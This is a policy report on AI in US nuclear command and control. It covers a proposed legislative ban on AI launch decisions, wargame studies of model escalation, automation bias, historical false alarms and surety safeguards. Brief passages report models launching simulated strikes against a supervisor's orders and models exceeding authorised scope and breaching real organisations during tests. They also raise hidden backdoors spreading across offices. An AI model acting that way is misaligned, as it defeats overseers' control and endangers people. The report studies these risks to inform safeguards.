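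The two chambers' staffs have been negotiating a compromise, and it is unclear whether the launch ban will survive. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as more favourable to industry and innovation and the Senate as sometimes "more rigid". MeriTalk's summary of the House bill mentions a programme for reporting AI incidents but no launch ban. However, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) does not list the ban among the main unresolved differences, which include a proposed command for autonomous systems and limits on contractors' share buybacks.

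On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a large package to fund the government beyond 11 December. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the package might include the defence act. Thune said the act had "come together" well enough to pass if attached to another bill, and that its text might be released that weekend. When the report was published on 4 December, no final text was public and the launch ban was still a proposal.

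If Congress does not finish the bills by 3 January 2027, they expire. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who co-wrote the language on which the committee's text is based, is in line to chair the Senate committee. The ban would therefore have a good chance of returning in the next defence bill, though Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

### What a statute could do that a contract cannot

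A statutory ban would apply to every office in the Pentagon and every model it used. The Pentagon could not avoid the ban by switching to a more willing supplier, because a supplier's consent would not make the use lawful. Existing contracts that allow "any lawful use" would no longer permit the banned use, even without renegotiation. Hegseth could not remove the ban by memo, and suppliers could insist on it without risking designation as a supply-chain risk.

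Congress can back up a ban by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on the prohibited use. Federal officials who knowingly break a spending restriction can face criminal penalties. Prosecutors almost never seek these penalties, but military lawyers and budget officers still take the restrictions seriously, and either can delay a programme.

However, secrecy would make violations hard to spot, as it does with contracts. The armed services committees learn about nuclear plans mainly from the Pentagon, which they oversee. A ban on AI launch decisions does not require the Pentagon to reveal which software its warning centres use. Gillibrand's notification rule would help, but only if officials categorised the software honestly.

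Courts would probably do little to enforce a launch ban. A person who sues the federal government must show a concrete injury, and a citizen who fears nuclear war shares that fear with everyone else. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government would intercept their communications. In 2000 a federal appeals court refused to hear a case from members of Congress who argued that the air war over Kosovo was illegal. Anthropic could sue because the government had cut it off from contracts. If the Pentagon secretly broke a launch ban, perhaps nobody would have a comparable injury until a missile was launched.

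Waivers could also weaken the law. Congress has paid some attention to them, and LawAI lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act. The committee's launch ban has no exceptions, as the Arms Control Association describes it. But negotiators could easily concede a national security waiver, which would let officials suspend the ban in the kind of crisis it was written for.

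Finally, a president might claim that Congress cannot restrict how the commander in chief uses nuclear weapons. Presidents of both parties have made similar claims about other wartime laws, and the defence bill stalled over a war that Congress had not authorised. A clear ban would put the president in a weaker legal position than section 1638 does. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, which appears to include a rule that humans must make launch decisions.

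No court could settle that argument in the minutes before a launch, so the ban would have to work much earlier, when a programme office asks for money to connect a model to the launch system and a military lawyer decides whether to approve it.

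## Simulated nuclear crises and what human approval is worth

The Senate committee's launch ban, OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions and Gen. Cotton's assurances all rely on a person making the final choice. That person protects against a bad recommendation only if they recognise it and reject it. Researchers have tested what language models recommend in simulated nuclear crises and, separately, how readily people accept a machine's output.

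### Payne's 21 games

In the best-known simulation, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead two invented nuclear powers against each other. The countries, Alpha and Beta, loosely resembled the superpowers of the early Cold War. Alpha had more warheads and Beta had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

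On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps, and ten nuclear ones. Payne scored the actions from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres), but the models received only written descriptions.

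The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The simulation showed the opponent the result but did not disclose that it was an accident.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions, so threats mostly failed. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it reached the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use in one game out of six, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would probably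 have called GPT-5.2 the safest of the three models.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that followed less severe nuclear choices by GPT-5.2. In one of those accidents, the model had ordered tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but the simulation turned them into an attack on cities.

### What the 95 per cent counts

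Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that at least one tactical weapon went off in 20 of the 21 matches. The announcement from King's College London made the milder claim that the models escalated by "threatening nuclear strikes" in 95 per cent of scenarios. Payne's paper supports both. One passage reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and such signalling can be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. A later passage reports that 95 per cent of games involved "tactical nuclear use", which Payne defines as any action scored 450 or higher.

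That definition is too broad, as the top of the ladder shows.

| Score | Action | Strikes the enemy with a nuclear weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | Nuclear Threat | No |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Yes, a military target |
| 575 | Escalatory Nuclear Action | Yes, a base in the enemy's homeland |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Yes, several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | No, it targets cities and demands surrender |
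| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | No, it prepares a strategic strike |
| 1,000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Yes, the capital and population centres |

A game in which one side went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would therefore count as tactical use. Payne's appendix mentions three cases in which a strategic threat received less than full weight in the scoring, apparently because nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If nobody used one later in those games, the count would fall from 20 games (95 per cent) to 17 (81 per cent). Accidents may also have inflated the count, since a single step up turns a threat at 350 into a strike at 450. Most of the games probably included nuclear use, but 95 per cent is best read as an upper limit.

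The figure also describes whole games rather than individual decisions. Of roughly 650 choices in the tournament, Payne lists 28 at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, so the response could be observed. The 28 exclude choices made on the last turn of a game, but most of the models' choices were still below 450.

### Earlier and later tests

Payne built on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. They tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by putting each in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed significant initial escalation, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. The same article describes similar results from a 2025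 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

A much larger test gives lower figures than Payne's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model played the role of adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

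Part of the gap between 1.9 and 95 per cent comes from the number of decisions in each game. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.981³¹). The choices were not independent, because one strike made another more likely, but a small risk per decision can still become a large risk over a whole crisis.

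Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. An officer who asked once could get a recommendation that the same model would not repeat if the options were reordered. A supplier or buyer that runs each test question only once would miss this inconsistency.

Other researchers suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a smaller wargame with three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers. In the first two, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war. In the third, one side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon used. The organisers ran each version only a few times and let the players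 write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, quoted in the same article, offer the main rival explanation. They blame training texts that are full of coercion and deterrence theory and contain much less about backing down. The cause affects who can fix the problem. If it is the training texts, the supplier has to retrain the model. If it is the objective, the military user creates the risk by typing that objective in, and the supplier cannot rule out the risk before delivery.

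Users can also reduce the risk. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising results from a 14-day wargame that tested two changes users can make with little expertise. The experiment used one small model without safety training, and the benefit lasts only as long as users keep making the changes.

### Objections to the simulations

Payne gave the models roles to play and told them that Beta's leader was unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so some of Gemini's erratic behaviour may have been accurate role-play. The scenarios were also leading. One stated that failing to strike first "means certain destruction", and another that "all options must be considered". Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios such as these, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story.

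Payne replies to the charge of priming that each model played both countries and kept its own style, and that identical scripts produced very different behaviour. This shows that the script did not determine everything, but it could still have affected the models' general level of aggression. Payne also had no human players under the same rules, which rewarded escalation, so nobody knows how many people would have resorted to nuclear weapons to avoid losing.

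Nothing was at stake for the models, and a player who knows that nobody will die may take risks that a real adviser would not. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Herbert Lin similarly writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people without a genuine fear of nuclear war are probably not the best people to decide on it. The results are still relevant, because a model in a warning centre would also receive only text and data, and might have no reliable way to tell an exercise from a war.

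Newer models have since replaced the ones Payne tested, as he expected, so his exact percentages may already be out of date. The variation between models is harder to dismiss, since 27 of the 28 pairs of models that Jensen and colleagues compared on escalation differed significantly. The Pentagon wants to be able to switch suppliers easily, and each switch could change the advice its officers receive in a crisis, even if every contract contained the same promise of human control.

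Payne told Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that his concern was models that advise human strategists, and that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". The experiments are good evidence that such advice can change with a deadline, an objective or a second attempt, and the person who approves the recommendation might not see any of these.

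### How people treat a machine's advice

Experts might reject a model's aggressive advice if they would have chosen differently themselves. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of national security experts and language models. In teams, 214 experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated the teams' responses. The game had no nuclear options. The experts and models broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models' responses could be more aggressive. The models also failed to represent different kinds of people, as their choices did not change significantly when they were told that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

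So an expert would sometimes have good reason to overrule a model. The experiment does not show whether experts would do so, because they never saw the models' answers.

Horowitz and Kahn tested that second step in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system, and the researchers looked at when they followed it. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether participants followed the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

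The participants were ordinary adults who faced no real missile threat, so the study does not measure how often a trained warning crew would defer to its software. The pattern it found is still a problem for the Pentagon, which has given AI tools to over a million people in a few months. Many of them will have used a chatbot and perhaps taken a short course, which could put them in the group that knows a little about AI.

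Human review can catch far fewer errors when the reviewer defers to the software, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that software wrongly reports an attack in one of every 1,000 ambiguous events, and that an officer who checks separately would accept a false report one time in 100. If the two judgments are independent, a false report gets past both once in 100,000 events. If the officer instead accepts the software's report without checking nine times in ten, a false report gets through about once in 1,100 events. The officer then catches only about a tenth of the false reports, even though the system still has a human in the loop.

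### Approving what software has already selected

The main argument of Shanahan (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is that even a sceptical officer can judge only the information they receive. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once led Project Maven, agrees that people must make launch decisions and thinks a ban on automated launch is relatively easy to write. He worries more about AI outside the nuclear system. The Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and a vast number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could.

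Suppose that, during a conventional war, an image-recognition model labels trucks at an enemy base as missile launchers getting ready to fire. A language model summarises the night's intelligence and, for brevity, leaves out an analyst's note that the trucks have been there for a month. A planning tool uses the summary to list three ways to strike first. Officers approve the label, the summary and the list in turn. The president then reads a consistent briefing and chooses an option.

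A person made every formal decision, but whether an attack was coming was largely settled before the president saw anything. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped their understanding, and that a crisis may leave no time to ask. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to start studying how AI can indirectly influence nuclear decisions now.

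Disclosing that AI contributed to a briefing would help, but the president still would not know what the software left out. The briefing would also need to include the strongest evidence against its conclusion and the source of that evidence.

### What real control needs

Human approval most obviously requires time, which the duty officer facing 40 possible launches did not have. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI can speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Faster software leaves people more time for review only if commanders don't respond by demanding faster answers. A contract could set a minimum review time for each type of recommendation, although an incoming missile might leave too little time to comply.

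People also need information that has not passed through the same software. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case that begins with a fictional missile strike in an exercise. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second puts the summary in a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The officer sees three reports that agree, but all three come from the same invented event. A separate sensor or a call to someone at the scene would provide an independent check. Asking a second model to read the same briefing would add very little.

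The reviewer must have the authority to refuse in practice as well as on paper. An officer who passes on a false warning can say that the software recommended it, while one who holds back a true warning may be blamed for the loss of a city. Approval will usually be safer for an officer's career unless commanders protect people who reject a recommendation in good faith. A rule could also make warnings expire unless somebody confirms them, but then a warning of a real attack could expire too.

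Some governments may not want anyone to have that authority. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed British members of parliament and the public about a hypothetical crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes a nuclear threat against any country that helps Estonia. Their findings suggest that automating such a threat could make it more believable. A state that wants to coerce others would then have a reason to remove human control, or at least to claim that it had.

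Finally, reviewers need training that teaches them when the software fails. General familiarity with AI may not be enough, given what Horowitz and Kahn found. A better method is to insert known errors into exercises and count how many the crew catches. If a crew approves nearly all of the planted errors, its approval provides little protection, regardless of the officers' rank. The count would also give a contract or statute a measurable standard, which phrases like "appropriate levels of human judgment" do not provide.

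### Models that exceed their authority

These conditions assume that the software waits for an answer. In 2026, developers found that some models did not reliably wait. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Neither case involved nuclear systems, and a model that only ranks warnings has far fewer ways to act than one with network access.

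The bill by Senators Banks and Gillibrand that Vincent describes would require large AI contractors to report unprompted autonomous actions and evasions of safeguards to the Pentagon. These reports would help buyers decide which models to keep away from sensitive systems.

A contract cannot bind the model, so a clause that reserves a decision for a human works only if the Pentagon and the supplier build a system in which the model cannot make that decision. For a warning tool, this could mean giving the software no credentials to send messages up the chain of command, so that an officer has to send each one from a separate terminal.

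## How nuclear forces guard against unauthorised and mistaken launch

Keeping credentials away from software follows a principle that nuclear forces have long applied to people. A crew member might disobey, panic or make a mistake, so the US military tries to ensure that no single person below the president, and no single broken part, can set off a weapon. These arrangements, called nuclear surety, rely far less on promises than a contract does.

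### Locks, codes and pairs of people

The innermost checks are inside the warhead. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance that a weapon will detonate prematurely in normal conditions during its lifetime, and one in a million in a credible accident. Designers therefore seal the parts needed for a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy such as lightning. Two independent switches, called stronglinks, control whether energy can cross the barrier. One lets it through only after receiving a unique pattern of pulses that shows human intent. A person has to enter this pattern, because the rules forbid storing it in the weapon. The other usually lets energy through only when sensors show that the weapon is on its expected flight path. A deliberately fragile part, the weaklink, disables the weapon in a fire or crash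 by failing before the stronglinks do.

These parts mainly prevent accidents. Some weapons also have a permissive action link to prevent deliberate misuse, a lock that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Missile, submarine and bomber crews also need an authorisation code, which arrives in a message from outside after the president orders an attack, so a crew that decided to start a war by itself would not have the code.

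The military also screens the people who handle the weapons. Each undergoes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of files and qualifications, and an interview. Supervisors then keep reassessing them. Under the two-person rule, at least two of these people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised act. The Pentagon shares responsibility for surety with the National Nuclear Security Administration, and both test their security through exercises and inspections.

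These safeguards would not stop a crew from carrying out a genuine order that the president gave because of a false warning, so the warning itself must also be checked. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) described these checks to the Senate. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. A fault that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. Officers at four command posts then assess the data in up to three stages of conference, and the president joins only the last. In 1979 they held 78 first-stage conferences about possible threats to North America, as well as 1,544 routine ones. Four events in 1979 and 1980 reached the second stage, and none reached the third.

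### The false alarm of November 1979

One of those four events began on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the more familiar account, in which someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. NORAD officials had earlier asked for a separate test computer but were turned down for lack of funds.

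The separation between test data and real data had therefore failed, but the direct links from the sensors still worked. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter. Officers at other command posts received some data straight from the satellites and radars, and noticed within 60 seconds that it did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way while the radars showed none. A second-stage conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

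Brown wanted to reassure the president, and other accounts are less comforting. He wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert. A later National Security Archive posting says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with the six minutes Brown gave. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also says that low tension with the Soviet Union made officers sceptical from the start. In a crisis they might have been more likely to believe the display.

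Herbert Lin argues that the alarm would have fooled an AI. It probably would have fooled one that read only NORAD's display. But if Brown's account is right, an AI that read the satellites and radars directly would have had good evidence that nothing was coming.

Seven months later, a faulty chip at NORAD began replacing zeros with twos in the counts of incoming missiles it sent to other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines, but the direct feeds from the sensors again showed no missiles. Until then, the bombers' duty officer had orders to alert them on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that afterwards he had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' under most conditions. NORAD also installed a screen that showed what it was sending out, which it could not see before. GAO, Congress's auditor, thought the various changes should prevent either fault from recurring.

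### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

The Soviet false alarm came at a worse time, when political tension was high over American plans to put new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which resembled a rocket's flame.

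Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had many automated checks to consult. He recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that an alert had to pass 28 or 29 "security levels", and that the computer rated this one's reliability as "highest". The Register (2013) quotes him as saying that his team checked every system "on 30 levels" and found them all correct. But a working computer can correctly process a false signal, so these checks could all pass and the alert still be wrong if the satellites had mistaken sunlight for missiles.

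Petrov's judgment was the safeguard that worked, with some help from a separate group of operators who told him they had registered no missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and found it odd that the alert had passed every check so easily. He reported a malfunction, although he put the odds of a false alarm at only 50-50.

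Petrov's case is weak evidence for the value of a human in the loop. Protocol required him to rely on the computer readouts, so he prevented the error by departing from it. He believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have raised the alarm. How much his decision prevented is also uncertain. The BBC says the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if its leadership had believed the warning, but Russia's mission to the United Nations has said that retaliation requires confirmation from several sources.

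### Six warheads leave Minot

The third case did not involve a warning system. In August 2007 the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles without warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. A B-52 bomber carried them in two groups of six, each on a mounting called a pylon. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that staff at Minot decided to swap one of the two scheduled pylons for another. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used every day, so the crews collected the original pylon, whose six missiles still contained nuclear warheads.

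Four groups should have caught this but did not check properly: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the aircrew inspected only one pylon, the one without nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Barksdale, where the missiles sat unnoticed for nine hours until the local towing crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. For over 36 hours, nobody had noticed that the warheads were missing, according to the chairman's opening statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

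The Defense Science Board found that the checks had decayed gradually. The storage crew was supposed to spend about 45 minutes on its inspection before anyone did anything else, but towing crews had begun hitching up the trailer before it was finished. Some crews did not think that "verify" required them to look at the payload. A sheet of paper had replaced the placards and orange cones that once marked harmless missiles. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover by serial number for bomber weapons, though it still required one for land-based missile warheads. Inspectors had missed these changes. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, reports that a later review recommended fewer inspections, so adding more is not necessarily the remedy.

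Air Force generals told the Senate that the weapons were never unsafe and never left the hands of US airmen. The risk of an unauthorised attack was small, because the bomber's crew did not know they had nuclear warheads and had no code to use them. But Senator Carl Levin pointed out that the crew might have jettisoned the missiles in bad weather without knowing what they were dropping.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

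Suppose that a false alarm has to get past five checks, and that each check misses it one time in 100. If the checks are independent, so that a failure of one makes a failure of another no more likely, all five fail together with a probability of

(1/100)⁵ = 1 in 10,000,000,000.

If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single fault that defeats all five checks at once, the total risk rises to about 1 in 1,000, ten million times higher than before. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared fault, so making the fault ten times rarer would cut the total about tenfold, while adding a sixth check with the same weakness would barely change it.

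With 78 possible threats a year, as in 1979, five independent checks would let a false alarm through about once in 130 million years, but with the shared fault it would happen about once in 13 years. The failure rates are invented, but they show why safety engineers worry more about common causes of failure than about adding layers.

At Minot, the common cause was the crews' shared belief that the missiles were harmless. If each of the four groups independently skipped its check one time in ten, all four would skip theirs once in 10,000 moves. But if that belief made each group skip its check nine times in ten, all four would skip theirs about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

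### How one AI model could defeat several layers

A military that used the same AI model at several stages would create a common cause of error. A warning centre might use the model to remove false tracks, an intelligence office to summarise reports, and a planning staff to draft options. If the model could not recognise an unusual reflection of sunlight, it might report a launch, present that report as reliable in the summary, and draft options based on it. The same error would then make all three offices appear to agree.

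The table shows the effect if the model errs one time in 100 and the same error defeats every check that depends on it.

| Arrangement | Chance that all five checks fail |
|---|---|
| Five independent checks | 1 in 10 billion |
| One model behind three checks, two independent | 1 in 1 million |
| One model behind all five checks | 1 in 100 |

The model is as accurate as the checks it replaces in every row, so testing each office's tool separately would not reveal the problem. An added human check helps less than it seems to if automation bias leads officers to defer to the software.

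Sabotage makes this worse. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the opacity of large models can let exploits spread unnoticed, so one hidden backdoor might affect every office that uses the model. Shanahan also expects errors from flawed or manipulated models to spread through connected systems, especially where people supervise them too little. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a blog post, argues that people cannot be certain an AI's assessment is right because they do not normally know how it reaches its conclusions. Opacity also makes errors hard to trace. Engineers eventually traced the 1980 alarms to a suspect chip, but a wrong judgment in a large model may have no single faulty part.

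Buying models from different companies would help, though probably less than the number of suppliers suggests. Companies train on overlapping data, so their models can miss the same things. For example, in Payne's simulated crises, models from three companies never made a concession. A radar, a phone call to someone at the scene, or a simple program that compares NORAD's display with the raw sensor data would be a more independent check. AI can also be a useful extra check if nothing else depends on it. A camera system that read serial numbers might have stopped the Minot missiles before they left the storage building.

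### What surety does not guard against

The Pentagon's rules make the president the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons. The codes prove that an order comes from the president, but nobody has to confirm that the reasons for it are sound. If a president orders an attack in a rage or because of a false briefing, the locks that stop a rogue crew will still open. The two-person rule covers the people who handle the weapons, not the president. Officers must refuse a plainly illegal order, but an order to retaliate against a reported attack would probably look legal to them.

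A false warning can influence a launch order before the president hears of the warning. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary quoted by the National Security Archive, described a night when an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. The aide later raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was convinced that the United States had to hit back. About a minute before he meant to call the president, he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The Senate committee's proposed ban on AI launch decisions would not cover a case like this.

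### Should a second official have to consent?

One remedy would extend the two-person rule upwards, so that the president could not launch without the consent of another official, such as the vice president or the defense secretary. It seems odd that one person can start a nuclear war when opening a weapons store takes two. A second official could stop a president who was drunk, ill or acting out of anger, and having to explain the order might expose a weak reason for it. A rough precedent dates from the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out an unusual order. He had no clear authority to do this, and a law would at least settle who may object.

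The main argument against requiring a second official to agree to a launch is that there may not be time. An enemy's submarine-launched missiles could arrive within minutes, and the second official might be asleep, out of contact or dead. An enemy who knew that two people had to agree might try to kill either of them, or might doubt that the United States would retaliate at all. A line of successors for the second official would reduce this problem but complicate the procedure. Opponents can also argue that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and that Congress cannot give a subordinate a veto. The veto might also do little to restrain a president who could dismiss that subordinate on the spot.

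A second person also adds less protection when both have heard the same false briefing. If the official would refuse nine in ten orders that come from a president's bad judgment, the risk from those orders falls by 90%. But a false warning may look just as convincing to the official as to the president, and if the official would therefore refuse only one in ten of the orders it prompts, that risk falls by only 10%.

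The case for consent is therefore strongest when the president wants to use nuclear weapons first and no attack is under way, because there is usually time for a second opinion and deterrence does not depend on an instant answer. A second opinion is less useful after a reported attack, when delay is riskier. Better evidence and a policy of waiting for it would help more in that case, although the United States might lose some of its land-based missiles by waiting if the attack were real.

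### Which features could carry over to military AI

Several surety rules would work for AI with little change. A separate Department of Defense manual requires people, equipment and software to be certified before they are used in operations with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon could require the same certification for any model that feeds a nuclear warning or planning system, and repeat it after each update. It could also screen the people who train or update the model and require two of them to approve any change. Both would need to understand the change, which would be hard because even a model's makers cannot fully explain its behaviour.

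The signed handover by serial number has a software equivalent. Engineers can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Each office can then check that the fingerprint matches the certified version's before using the model. The fingerprint has to be computed from the files that are running, because records can be wrong, as they were at Minot, where crews trusted paperwork that described the wrong missiles. A matching fingerprint shows only that the model is the one that passed the tests, and the tests may have missed a flaw.

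The stronglink is perhaps the best idea to borrow. Its designers keep the signal for human intent out of the weapon, so a fault inside the weapon cannot supply it. Similarly, a code that releases a warning or an order should not exist anywhere the model can read it. The handbook also describes safety in terms of how things fail, and favours safeguards that work without human intervention. A decision tool could, for example, automatically withdraw its recommendation and return officers to the raw data if it loses a connection or sensors conflict.

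Other protections work because warheads are physical objects and there are few of them. After Minot, the Air Force checked every nuclear weapon in its custody. Nobody can count the copies of a stolen model that way, and its owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. Guards and fences delay someone stealing a warhead, but they do little against someone copying files over a network. The two-person rule is practical for a small number of weapons, but not for the more than a million people who have used the Pentagon's AI platform.

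The one-in-a-billion standard does not transfer to language models either. Engineers can analyse how a switch responds to heat, shock and lightning, and a stronglink locks when it receives the wrong pattern. A language model responds to almost any text, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of what it might encounter. But the sensors, message terminals and launch codes around the model are still physical and fairly few, so the Pentagon can apply its strictest rules to them. It can also require at least one path from the sensors to the president that bypasses the model.

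## Promises between governments and whether they can be verified

Even if the United States locks its own warheads and keeps AI away from its own launch terminals, it could suffer a nuclear attack because another country's software misidentified sunlight as missiles. Other countries run the same risk from American software. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which lists no promise from Israel or North Korea. None of the seven has given the others a way to check that it is keeping its promise.

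### The promises in order

| Date | Who | Promise | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference |
| 2024 | United States, Britain, France, Pakistan and others | Almost the same words as in 2022 | "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in South Korea |
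| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Affirmation at a meeting |
| February 2026 | India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament |
| May 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases, both when officials inform the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and when they carry them out | National report to the NPT conference |
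| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report to the NPT conference (unofficial translation) |
| September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | AI "must be kept under human control" (Chinese account); a dialogue and an incident channel (US account) | Separate summaries of one meeting |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description to CNBC |

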